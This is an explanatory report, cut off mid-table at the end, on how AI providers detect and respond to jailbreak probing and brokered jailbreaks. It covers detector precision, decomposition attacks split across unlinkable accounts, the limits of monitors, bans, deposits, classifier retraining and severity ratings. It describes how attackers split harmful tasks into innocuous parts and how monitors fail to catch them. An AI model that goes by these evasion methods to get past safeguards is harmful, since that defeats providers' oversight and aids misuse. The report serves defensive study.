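These results are good, but the data were artificial. Software had split the harmful projects into parts, and mostly the same tools were used for the training and test data. Accuracy fell only slightly, however, on the output of a tool that the researchers had kept out of training. "Blocked at least one part" is also a generous measure, because blocking only the last part counts as a full success even if the system answered all the others. Because TwinGate does not use identities, a request may match an earlier one from a stranger. Such a match can justify withholding one answer, but it is poor evidence against the person who asked.

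### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to probers. Its detector catches 90% of probers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, so it flags 90 probers and 9,999 other accounts. Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged accounts belong to probers, which is a precision of about 0.9%, or one in 112.

This is the base-rate problem. When a detector looks for something very rare, even a small false-positive rate produces more false flags than true ones. The table compares different detectors on the same accounts.

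| Probers caught | Other accounts flagged | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

Catching every prober barely changes the precision, but cutting the false-flag rate to 0.01% raises it to nearly half. In general, about half of the flags are right when the false-flag rate roughly equals the share of accounts that belong to probers, which is 0.01% here. No provider knows that share exactly, so it can't calculate its precision in advance and has to check a sample of flagged accounts to count how many were flagged correctly.

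A detector with a high AUC can still have this problem, because AUC doesn't reflect how rare probers are. The BERT classifier that Hawkins and colleagues trained had an AUC of 0.997, but its accuracy figures imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 1.5% of ordinary prompts, which is worse than the first row of the table. Giarrusso and colleagues argue that missed attacks are more serious than false positives, which only block harmless prompts. This may be right for a single answer about a dangerous subject, but it is much less convincing when the flag applies to an account whose owner could lose access.

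Recent detectors have lower false-flag rates. On ordinary coding sessions, Alfano and colleagues' stricter threshold flagged 0.09%, or three sessions in 3,217. If that rate applied to accounts, and the detector caught 80% of probers, a million accounts with 100 probers among them would produce about 900 false flags and 80 true ones. But an account contains many sessions, and each is another chance for an error. If errors were independent, an honest programmer with 100 sessions would have about a 9% chance of at least one false flag. TwinGate's limit of 0.2% applies to single requests, so under the same assumption someone who sent 500 harmless requests could have a chance as high as 63%. Real errors cluster on certain people and subjects, which spares most users but flags a few repeatedly.

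A provider would also struggle to prove that its detector's false-flag rate had reached 0.01%. One of the language models that Alfano and colleagues tested flagged none of the 3,217 coding sessions, but that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to 0.12%. By the same calculation, demonstrating a rate below 0.01% would take nearly 40,000 harmless sessions without a false flag.

A provider can also raise precision by searching a smaller group in which probers are more common. Suppose it looks only at 10,000 accounts that have had requests refused in several subjects, and all 100 probers are among them. The original detector, with its 1% false-flag rate, would produce 90 true flags and 99 false ones. But honest people in this group resemble probers more than the average user does, so the detector will wrongly flag more of them. Alfano and colleagues' looser threshold flagged 0.56%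 of ordinary coding sessions but 5.44% of the harmless sessions in their main test, which were harder to tell from misuse. At a 5.44% false-flag rate, the smaller group would yield about 540 false flags, and precision would drop to 14%.

A second check therefore has to add evidence that the first one lacked. Suppose reviewers examine the 10,089 accounts from the original example, confirm 90% of the probers and clear 99% of the honest users. That would leave 81 probers and about 100 honest users on the list. At ten minutes an account, though, the review would take almost 1,700 hours, or most of a year for one full-time reviewer. If the first check had a false-flag rate of 0.01%, reviewers would have only 190 accounts to examine and could finish in 32 hours.

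How precise a flag must be depends on what the provider does with it. A precision of 0.9% may be good enough for choosing which accounts a more expensive model should examine next, since a mistake uses only a little computing time and the user never notices. It is far too low for the last step of Brown and colleagues' design, in which a flagged user loses access at once. In the original example, that rule would shut out 111 honest users for every prober, so the provider should review a flagged account before punishing the user.

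## Can probing be detected when it is spread over many accounts?

Brokerage divides the work among people whose accounts have no visible connection, so a detector that follows one user's history covers only part of what they do. In the book-spoiling business, Ana tests the reading assistant from her own accounts, Ben serves customers from his, and Dev has no account with the publisher. The publisher sees the requests and answers, but not Ana selling her method to Ben or Ben's page passing an ending to Dev.

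The publisher therefore needs linkage, evidence that ties requests or accounts to the same person or group. Providers can sometimes get it on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes tracing about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese AI developers, which were training their own models on Claude's answers, a different offence from jailbreaking. The clues included shared payment methods, coordinated timing, network addresses and technical data attached to the requests. In some cases, other companies had also seen the same people on their platforms.

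One reseller in that investigation ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Linking the accounts to the reseller would not by itself reveal which customer sent which request. Ben's business poses the same problem on a smaller scale, since everyone who uses his page sends requests through one account.

### Comparing requests across accounts

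A provider that can't link accounts can still compare the requests they send. TwinGate, from Sun and colleagues, compares single requests. Some of the researchers behind the per-user buffer have since built a monitor that compares whole sessions in which AI agents carry out tasks (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*). One model scores how suspicious each new request is, and the monitor groups it with others of similar meaning, whoever sent them. When a group has collected enough suspicious requests, a second model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

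The researchers split each simulated cyberattack among several accounts and hid it in ordinary coding and web-browsing traffic. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 81% to 87% of the attacks and wrongly refused 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A second monitor, which read one conversation at a time, caught 75% and wrongly refused 2.7%. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the first monitor caught 66% of the attacks and the second caught 55%, and both wrongly refused about 1.5% of harmless conversations. Brown and colleagues found that the first monitor's advantage narrows when harmless traffic grows very large, as it would at a major provider.

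Six testers spent two months trying to defeat the monitor. Brown and colleagues' most useful finding about probing was that the monitor caught ordinary jailbreak attempts as well as divided attacks, because the testers reused variants of one attempt under different user names. A finder like Ana would probably leave similar traces. The researchers say that the monitor does not solve the problem and that a determined attacker can still hide some of the evidence.

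Comparison also fails when harmless users resemble each other as much as the attackers do. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied this in real chat logs with simulated model-copying campaigns added. A campaign could be detected only if its accounts stood out more than that week's most coordinated group of harmless users. Harmless users coordinate quite a lot, as when hundreds of students ask about the same homework or a company sends one template from several accounts.

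Khilar's monitors caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. But in one test, harmless groups running a standard set of maths problems through the model set off an alarm in about four weeks out of five. When the campaign controlled 2.5% of accounts or fewer, no detector was both sensitive and reliable. Khilar expects resellers who forward real customers' requests to be the hardest case, though the study didn't simulate one. A jailbreak seller's customers should be easier to notice than an ordinary reseller's, because they ask for things that most people don't.

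### Two situations with identical records

In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ask what a provider would need to know to stop harmful tasks that someone has split into parts, each innocuous enough for a model to answer. They consider the worst case, in which harmless users and attackers make exactly the same requests. Two members of the team also helped design TwinGate.

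The answer depends on the distinction between linkable groups and access coalitions. A linkable group is a set of requests that the provider can connect using accounts, timing and other technical data. An access coalition is a person or group who can combine the answers. If Ana uses three accounts that the provider can't connect, she is one access coalition spread over three linkable groups. Ben's account is a single linkable group, but it serves many access coalitions if his customers don't share their answers.

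Suppose the reading assistant receives three questions about the same novel, each from a different account: who had a key to the study, which guest is left-handed, and who left the house before midnight. No single answer gives away the ending, so the publisher allows each question, but the three answers together identify the murderer. The accounts could all belong to Ana, or to three readers who have never met. The questions, accounts and times would be the same in either case.

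Whatever rule the publisher follows, it has the same information in both situations when the first question arrives, so it makes the same decision. The records therefore stay identical, and the same reasoning applies to the second and third questions. Adding chance to the rule doesn't help, because the same coin tosses would lead to the same decisions. If the publisher answers all three questions, Ana learns who the murderer is while each of the strangers has one clue, so the publisher can't stop Ana without following a rule that would also refuse a stranger.

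Summaries, classifier scores and readings of the model's activations are all derived from the same requests, so they are the same in both situations. To tell the situations apart, the provider needs information from another source, however good its detector is.

### The cost to harmless users

The publisher could still stop Ana by refusing everyone who asks about the key. Sun and colleagues therefore calculate how much protection a provider can achieve with a given number of wrongful refusals.

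Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 harmless readers ask about the key, 20 about the left-handed guest and 30 about midnight, and that nothing distinguishes Ana's questions from theirs. Blocking one of the three questions is enough to stop her, and the question about the key is the cheapest to block, at a cost of 10 harmless refusals. If the publisher will accept only four refusals on average, it can block that question 40% of the time, and Ana succeeds the other 60%. When an attacker has one attempt at each part, Sun and colleagues prove that no rule can do better than this:

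share of attacks that succeed = 1 − (harmless requests blocked ÷ harmless requests that full protection would block)

When several harmful tasks have no parts in common, the provider calculates the cost of full protection by adding up the cost of the cheapest part of each task.

Sun and colleagues measure the cost to harmless users in two ways. The first is the share of matched requests that a policy blocks, where a matched request is a harmless one that asks for the same thing as part of a harmful task. The second is the share of all other harmless requests that it blocks. Total wrongful blocking combines them:

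b = p × M + (1 − p) × B

Here b is the share of all harmless requests that the provider blocks, and p is the share that are matched. The provider blocks a share M of the matched harmless requests and a share B of the others. If p is 2%, M is 1% and B is 0.5%, then b is 0.02 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.005, or 0.51%. Out of a million harmless requests, the provider blocks 200 of the 20,000 that are matched and 4,900 of the other 980,000, for a total of 5,100.

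The total can be low even when a few people have many of their harmless requests blocked. A policy that blocked a quarter of matched requests and no others would have a slightly lower b, at 0.5%, but would make the model nearly useless to some of the professionals who send them. The total also depends on the mix of traffic. One policy in the experiment blocked about 25% of matched requests, which came to 1.27% of all harmless requests when matched requests were about 5% of the harmless traffic, but only 0.016% when they were 0.06%. Sun and colleagues therefore set separate limits of 1% for matched requests and 0.5% for the others.

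### A test of ten policies

The experiment used 91 cybersecurity programming tasks, written for it and run only in an isolated environment. Commercial models refused each task as a whole, but a model answered every part when it was sent alone, and software checked that the parts worked together. The researchers then generated 11,393 matched requests, which asked for the same pieces of code in innocent settings, and checked that those answers also worked. The unrelated requests came from ordinary chatbot conversations.

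The ten policies were a baseline with no defence, eight detectors that a provider could build, and one policy that used a list no real provider has, showing exactly which requests supply which parts. Most of the tasks were used to train and adjust the policies, which left 21 for the main test. The table gives results for six of the policies when the attacker had one attempt at each part.

| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matched requests blocked | Other harmless requests blocked |
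|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Adapted version of Brown and colleagues' monitor | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Judge reading a running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.64% | 0.14% |
| Matching requests to known parts of tasks | 93.9% | 1.42% | 0% |
| Exact list of parts, with all accounts pooled | 0% | 22.3% | 0% |

Of the ten, the judge with a running summary stopped the most attacks while staying within the two limits, but it stopped fewer than 3% of them. On a second set of tasks, of kinds the detectors had not been trained on, at least 99% of attacks succeeded against every policy that stayed within the limits.

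The privileged policy's results show why understanding requests better is not enough. When the policy pooled everyone's requests, it stopped every attack but refused more than a fifth of the harmless people who wanted the same code. When it kept a separate record for each linkable group, on the second set of tasks, it stopped no attacks and refused nobody. Sun and colleagues also calculated that a policy given the access coalitions would stop every attack without refusing any harmless request.

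The ordinary detectors recognised parts of harmful tasks well. Five of eight scoring methods separated them from unrelated requests with an AUC between 0.97 and 0.99. Some also appeared to distinguish the original attack requests from the matched ones, but only because every matched request contained the same standard opening passage. After the researchers deleted it, AUC fell to between 0.49 and 0.54, about the same as guessing. Patterns like this in an artificial dataset can easily make a detector look more accurate than it is.

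These results look much worse than those from TwinGate's original test, but that test was easier. It didn't pair each part of a harmful project with harmless requests for the same thing, so recognising the part was often enough. The adapted TwinGate also processed only the opening of each long request, though a repaired version that processed much more still blocked nothing within the limits. Brown and colleagues' monitor also had an easier task in its original test, which used ordinary traffic, and a looser limit, as it wrongly refused 1.5% or more of harmless conversations.

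The comparison is somewhat unfair to the practical detectors. Four of them used the same small language model as a judge, and some came from systems that normally also read the model's answers or an agent's actions. Stronger versions might get closer to the privileged policy, but they could not exceed the limit set by the proof without new information about who shares the answers.

### When harmless users are recognisable

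The outlook is much better if harmless users come in stable groups that the provider recognises, and nobody can repeat a blocked attempt. Suppose most people who ask about the key to the study do so through libraries that have used the reading assistant for years. The publisher can answer the libraries and refuse the question when it comes from an unfamiliar account. Ana's new accounts then stand out, even though her wording is ordinary, because most other people who ask the question come through familiar libraries.

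Sun and colleagues calculated the difference this makes for the 91 tasks, assuming that the provider knows exactly which requests supply which parts. Stopping every attack meant blocking about 0.8% of matched requests if harmless users came in stable groups, which is within the limit, but 17.5% if every harmless user was a stranger to the provider. Real customers presumably fall in between, and the rule that protects everyone else would block some new customers doing honest work.

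Repeated attempts remove most of this protection. With stable groups and a 1% limit on blocking matched requests, the best possible policy would let 37% of attacks succeed if the attacker had two attempts at each part, and 92% with sixteen. The attacker learns from each decision whether the request got through, but the provider doesn't learn whether a refusal stopped an attacker or a harmless user.

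### How far the result applies to probing

The proof applies to attackers whose identities the provider cannot link. Real groups' accounts can often be linked, as the three AI developers' were through their payments and request data. Linking even some of the accounts can help the provider find the rest. In one of Khilar's experiments, comparing the content of requests recovered 96% to 100% of a campaign's accounts once 30% of them were known, although the calculation assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size.

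The harmful tasks also differ from most probing because each part of a split task is something a model should answer, whereas a prober often asks openly for disallowed help. Few harmless readers send thirty versions of "who is the murderer?", so the publisher can block such requests with little effect on anyone else. Blocking affects more honest users in subjects where they also have to reword their requests, as Mira did when the safeguards blocked a review of her code. This kind of detection is therefore likely to be harder for cybersecurity than for explosives.

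A provider that blocks every openly disallowed request may still not know that fifty failures on fifty accounts are part of one search for a jailbreak. If fifty people each try one version of a jailbreak, the records can look the same whether they are strangers or are sharing results. People who share results pool their knowledge of the safeguard, and a broker can sell that knowledge without using the provider's service again.

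It is unknown how often people split a task across unlinkable accounts. Sun and colleagues built their own harmless traffic because public records don't show who shares answers. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) presents another detector, which looks for requests with a common hidden goal. It also leaves open how often such splitting happens, because the study lacked access to providers' private logs. The detector is meant for monitoring and for choosing which cases to examine, not as a complete defence.

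### What further evidence could help

Timing can also help link accounts. Software that shares work among many accounts leaves patterns in when requests start and when their answers finish. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, started with a fifth of a campaign's accounts, which the provider had already identified, and used these patterns to rank other accounts by how likely they were to belong to the same campaign. For several kinds of software, the ranking reached an AUC between 0.92 and 1.00 within 20 minutes.

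But a legitimate company that spreads its work over several accounts produces the same pattern. In Khilar's words, "Timing shows that accounts share machinery, not why." Such a link is a good reason to review a group of accounts, but a poor reason to ban them. Timing also wouldn't connect Ana with Ben, since they work separately and use different software.

Sun and colleagues list other evidence that can help show who shares answers, including payment records, a user's reputation, and credentials that establish something about a person without revealing a name. A provider might also get trustworthy information about who receives an answer or what happens after it is used. Rate limits instead make repeated attempts harder.

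The provider can also restrict what people can do with the answers. Sun and colleagues suggest authorising users for particular kinds of work, limiting the model's tools, running its code in isolation, and controlling the release of its output. These measures can all make access harder for honest users. If the publisher asked for a library card, it could discover that three accounts belonged to Ana, but it would also turn away readers without one.

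## What do providers do once they have detected probing?

A provider can act against the person who is probing or against the jailbreak they found. Actions against the person range from refusing one request to filing a lawsuit. Brokerage makes these actions less effective, because banning Ana doesn't stop Dev from using her method through Ben's page. Repairing the safeguard affects everyone who relies on the method, but the provider first has to learn what the method is.

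Probing can break a provider's rules even when the prober wants nothing harmful. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20, forbid circumventing its safeguards and "unsolicited safety testing". Users who break these rules may lose access. Ana would be in breach from her first weekend of tests, and so would a well-meaning but uninvited researcher.

### From a refusal to a lawsuit

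| Response | Cost to a prober | Cost to a wrongly flagged user |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | One attempt, though the refusal is also a test result | One answer |
| Answer from a weaker model | One attempt at the stronger model | Some quality |
| Slower or narrower service | Time, and less reliable test results | Delays, and refusals that other users don't get |
| Human review | Nothing until the reviewer acts | Privacy, since a stranger reads the conversation |
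| Suspension | A wait, or the price of another account | Lost working days |
| Ban | The price of another account | The account and any work that depends on it |
| Referral to the police or a lawsuit | Possibly money or liberty | Possibly an investigation and legal costs |

A ban can hurt an honest user more than a prober like Ana. She can replace an account she opened for testing, but a programmer may have built a business on theirs.

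Providers need the least certainty to use the first two responses. Anthropic's Fable 5 sends blocked requests to an older model, and SC Media quotes OpenAI as saying that it may similarly "route prompts to safer or less capable models".

OpenAI can also delay its answers. A chatbot's answer normally appears as the model writes it, but *Safety checks*, OpenAI's guide for developers, says the company may hold back a suspicious user's answer while it runs additional checks. If the answer fails them, the user sees none of it. This is a reasonable response to a flag that is probably wrong, because an honest user loses only a few moments.

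A more serious response is to narrow the service. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that OpenAI's monitoring takes in more context for these users. The broader refusals should make probing less informative, since a request that fails on a flagged account might succeed on another. They could also hurt Ben, whose busy account would probably be flagged.

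If OpenAI flagged a malware analyst by mistake, the analyst would get refusals that colleagues don't. Neither announcement says whether OpenAI tells people about the flag or how they can have it removed. OpenAI acknowledges that its extra checks sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

Human review usually comes before the harsher responses. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which is mainly about violence, says trained staff read flagged activity along with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, escalate it or decide that the user broke the rules.

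Providers often warn users before suspending them. If a business that builds on OpenAI's models repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model. The delay gives an honest company time to find the customer responsible, but a dishonest one can use it to prepare. OpenAI has also introduced in-chat warnings and temporary account pauses to prevent violence.

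OpenAI asks developers to attach a safety identifier to each request so that it can block one end user without cutting off the whole business. The identifier is a code that stays the same for each end user but doesn't reveal a name. The system depends on honest developers, because identifiers are optional and the developer has to stop a blocked person from opening another account, and Ben has no reason to cooperate. OpenAI also says it can't currently unblock an identifier, which makes mistakes hard to correct.

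When OpenAI bans someone, it may close that person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. It notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, a standard most probing would not meet. A lawsuit, such as Microsoft's against Storm-2139, can reach people whom a ban would only inconvenience, but it is too slow and expensive to use against ordinary probers.

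### Investigation after the fact

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's safeguards from training to public release. According to a summary on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI's safeguards for models in public use are the model's own training, classifiers that block requests immediately, and later investigation. AI agents and human staff search for users connected with cyberattacks, biological weapons, unauthorised copying of models, or misbehaviour by the model itself.

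OpenAI considers it an advantage that investigators can gather information across several accounts. Brokerage calls for this because the evidence usually builds up slowly and is spread over several people. But investigators can't always link accounts, and may never connect Ana with Ben. The published list of targets also doesn't include jailbreaking as such, so someone probing for sexual content, for example, might attract less attention than someone probing for help with malware.

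OpenAI also has outsiders test its most capable models and their protections against misuse, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The company says that when a safeguard fails, it investigates even if no one was harmed. These are OpenAI's own accounts of its procedures, so they are better evidence of what it intends than of how often it succeeds.

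### What the ban figures leave out

OpenAI has disrupted and reported more than 40 malicious networks since it began publishing threat reports in 2024, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. A network can include a few accounts or many, so this figure doesn't show how many accounts were banned. NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* describes the accounts in OpenAI's February 2026 report, which belonged to romance scammers, influence operations and people linked to Chinese law enforcement. These are mostly cases of ordinary misuse.

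Other companies report their actions in different units, so the figures can't sensibly be added together. Anthropic traced about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three AI developers that were copying its models. Microsoft cancelled stolen keys but did not say how many. Google disrupted a group that had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. None of these figures measures action against people looking for jailbreaks.

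One case in the February report shows how little a refusal may achieve. A user asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested to OpenAI that the campaign had gone ahead without its model. The operation also used AI models running on its own machines. OpenAI would not have learned this if it had banned the user immediately.

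There is less evidence about wrongful bans. OpenAI lets users appeal and promises to correct mistakes, but its policies don't include the number of appeals or reversals. Those figures alone wouldn't establish how many bans were wrong. Suppose a provider bans 10,000 accounts, 500 of the owners appeal, and 100 win. The share of bans that were wrong would be 1% if every wrongly banned user appealed, but 20% if the people who appealed were typical of everyone banned. Either assumption could be wrong, because honest users may move to a competitor instead of appealing, and brokers may appeal routinely.

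A provider could better estimate how many of its bans are mistaken by having independent reviewers re-examine a random sample. To learn whether bans work, it would also need to know how many banned people return under another account, and how soon. The total number of bans doesn't measure either, and it can rise because abuse has increased, detection has improved, or the provider has become more careless.

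### Identity checks, verified access and deposits

Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, argues in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that account bans don't yet provide much protection, because a banned person can open a new account or buy one from a reseller. He says Anthropic has stopped people in China from creating Claude accounts, but everyone he knows there has one. His anecdote is about people who want ordinary access, but a banned prober could use the same market. The anecdote also fits Anthropic's discovery of a reseller running more than 20,000 accounts at once.

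Bans would work better if new accounts were harder to get. Providers can check identity documents, which makes it harder for one person to open fifty accounts, but someone else can pass the check and sell the account. Identity checks also exclude people without suitable documents and people with good reasons for staying anonymous, such as dissidents who fear that a government could obtain the provider's records. A provider that collects passports also creates a target for thieves.

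Verified access instead checks only the people who want the riskiest abilities. OpenAI runs one such programme, Daybreak, for cybersecurity, and offers Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, to vetted researchers. When it announced Astra, OpenAI planned to give full cybersecurity access to only a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. The company planned to give more defenders access later through Daybreak.

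This limits the damage more than a ban does, because an ordinary replacement account doesn't restore the riskiest abilities. It also means the provider decides who counts as a defender. A large bank can probably prove what it does more easily than Mira can for her online shop. Verified accounts also become more valuable to steal.

Gleave prefers deposits to identity checks. He suggests that a provider might require a $500 deposit for access to its newest model, without needing to know users' names. Honest users would spend the deposit on the service, but those banned early would lose whatever they hadn't spent.

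In the invented example from the discussion of resale, a seller spent $1,000 finding a jailbreak and made a profit of $1,500 before the repair. Losing three full deposits would wipe out that profit. If the seller had already used $200 of each deposit on searches it would have paid for anyway, it would take five bans. Deposits could therefore deter small sellers if the provider catches them several times per jailbreak. They would do little to deter a well-funded group, or thieves like Storm-2139 who use accounts someone else has paid for. A reseller could also spread one deposit over many customers.

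The cost to honest users depends on how accurate the bans are. The detector described earlier flagged 90 probers and 9,999 other accounts out of a million. If the provider banned them all and kept their full deposits, it would collect $45,000 from the probers and almost $5 million from the other accounts. A deposit scheme would need human review and refunds on appeal, if only because the provider would otherwise profit from its own mistakes.

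Many students, hobbyists and people in poorer countries cannot afford a $500 deposit, even a refundable one. Gleave suggests requiring it only for the newest model, which would let them keep using older ones. But wealthier users would still get better tools for reasons unrelated to how trustworthy they are.

Gleave also suggests letting accounts earn trust over time, under a pseudonym if the user prefers. A model could be more cautious with a new account and give more benefit of the doubt to one with a long record of legitimate work. Users would have to be patient, but they would not have to pay. Old accounts would become more attractive to resellers, and new customers would get most of the extra refusals.

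Intermediaries complicate all these measures. FAR.AI buys much of its access through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and Gleave doesn't think the developers know who is behind those requests. He proposes that such services pass on a stable identifier for each user. Since November 20, OpenAI has required services to get its approval before giving others direct access to its models. Approved operators must also investigate suspected misuse and align enforcement across their services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). This should help with legitimate intermediaries, but Ben would not have applied for approval.

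### How long to keep conversations

Stateful detection, human review and later investigation all require the provider to keep records of what people asked. If the publisher of the reading assistant deletes conversations after 30 days, it will lose the beginning of any probing that lasts three months. If it keeps them for years, it will have a detailed record of its customers' interests, worries and work, which employees could misuse, thieves could steal and courts could demand.

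The provider can reduce this risk by keeping less data. Brown and colleagues' detector needs only 30 requests per user, but it selects the ones that look most harmful. For an honest user, these may include the questions they would least like a stranger to read. Storing only suspicion scores would protect privacy better, but a reviewer couldn't check whether the scores were right.

Deletion can hurt a wrongly banned user too. If the conversations are gone by the time of the appeal, the reviewer has only the original decision to examine. One solution is to delete most conversations quickly but keep those that led to a penalty until the appeal deadline has passed. OpenAI says it limits reviewers' access to user information and binds them to confidentiality. Those rules reduce the risk from its own staff, but keeping the records at all still carries some risk.

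### Repair by retraining a classifier

A provider that has learned how a jailbreak works can repair the safeguard in two main ways. It can retrain the model to refuse, which Gleave describes as slow and expensive, or retrain the separate classifiers, which is much cheaper.

To retrain a classifier, the provider reproduces the jailbreak and applies it to many different harmful requests, so that the classifier learns the technique and not just one question. It also needs harmless requests that look similar, or the classifier will learn to block those too. After training, the provider tests the new classifier on fresh examples of the technique, on ordinary traffic and on older jailbreaks, since a change that blocks a new technique can let older ones through again. OpenAI ran tests of this kind before it released Astra, and has a team available around the clock to respond to new reports.

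Anthropic's update after the Amazon report shows that a provider can quickly train a classifier to detect a known technique. But this leaves the model unchanged, so the jailbreak may work again if someone finds a way past the classifier. Each update can also add false positives, and a provider that rushes may block a lot of legitimate work.

Gleave compares jailbreaks to zero-days, software flaws that attackers know about before the maker does. An attacker can use a zero-day quietly against a few targets, but wide use leads the maker to notice and fix it. A broker like Ben needs customers, so he can't keep a jailbreak quiet for long.

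In FAR.AI's experience, finding a universal jailbreak in the best-defended models takes weeks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a finder needs 21 days for each one and the provider repairs it five days after sales begin. With one finder, the seller has a working product less than a quarter of the time, which makes it hard to sell monthly subscriptions. The seller would need at least five finders to offer continuous service. Better detection and faster retraining both reduce the time the seller has a working product, even if the provider never identifies anyone involved.

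The advantage shrinks if one discovery leads easily to the next. A finder who can get past the new classifier with a small change to the old method doesn't need another three weeks.

### Sharing between providers

Some jailbreaks work on several companies' models, as the two that CERT/CC recorded did. If one provider repairs its safeguards and tells nobody, a broker can move customers to another model. Suppose a jailbreak works on three models that customers regard as equally good, and the providers block it after 6, 15 and 30 days. At five buyers a day and $50 a sale, the broker earns $7,500 before the last provider blocks it. If the first provider warned the other two and both blocked it by day 8, the broker would earn $2,000.

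Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, which gives them a way to warn each other about probing. The agreement alone doesn't show how often members use it or how quickly they act on what they receive, and it can't fix a weakness at a company that hasn't joined. The Forum's report on common safeguards and their limitations notes that classifiers and user monitoring may be relevant to businesses that build on these models. Those businesses are sometimes better placed than the provider to notice one customer's probing.

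A provider can train its own text classifier on jailbreak examples shared by another company. It can't simply install the other company's activation detector, because that depends on the inner workings of a particular model. Sharing information about people could help providers link accounts, and Anthropic's investigation of the three AI developers benefited from other companies having seen the same actors. But it could also harm honest users, because one company's mistaken ban could lead its competitors to ban them too.

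Gleave wants developers to go further and privately share the requests they train their models to refuse, perhaps through the Forum. He would be fairly comfortable publishing much of this material for cybersecurity. He is more cautious about biology, where an attacker could learn what to pursue from a list of questions that a model should never answer.

Companies may also be reluctant to share jailbreaks. At a FAR.AI workshop, participants considered asking developers to notify each other before training models whose reasoning people can't read. The notice would have revealed nothing about the method, but people worried about leaking trade secrets still resisted the idea. A working jailbreak is more sensitive than such a notice, and each additional company that receives one could leak it. Developers also disagree about which jailbreaks are urgent. Gleave says that when FAR.AI reported what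 it considered a serious universal jailbreak to one developer, the developer replied that fixing it was not on its roadmap. He says another developer treated similar results as a top priority.

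## How is the severity of a jailbreak rated?

In June 2026, a dispute about one jailbreak left users without access to Claude Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. Anthropic, Amazon and the US government had no common scale for rating the jailbreak, which Amazon's researchers had found. Anthropic published a draft scale soon after the model returned, and in November the Frontier Model Forum proposed one for the industry.

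### The Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on June 9. Three days later the US government put both under export controls, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, the company suspended both models for everyone.

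The order cited national security concerns, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The order came after the Amazon researchers reported that they had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the worry was that a jailbroken frontier model could give offensive hacking abilities to people who would misuse them.

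Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same work. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could find the same vulnerabilities. At least eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. If criminals could already get these results from other models, suspending Fable 5 did little to prevent that.

This is good evidence about the results in Amazon's report but weaker about the method. Katie Moussouris says the researchers used only known or planted flaws. Testing the method on flaws that weaker models can find can't show whether it would have uncovered flaws that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic says the method exposed no capability unique to its strongest models.

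The company nevertheless worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says that any answer that still gets through would lack the detail an attacker needs. The new classifier also causes more false positives in everyday programming.

On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic about "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, CAISI, had examined the safeguards from before and after the update and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That opinion of the old safeguards is hard to reconcile with an order that took the model off the market. With a common severity scale, the government might still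 have issued the order, but each side would have had to specify what it thought an attacker had gained.

Similar disputes are likely because jailbreaks will keep appearing. In June 2026, Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt, according to Resilient Cyber. Anthropic argues that without an agreed standard, developers can't tell which findings to fix first and governments can't tell when to act.

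### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected defenders early access to powerful models. A rater scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
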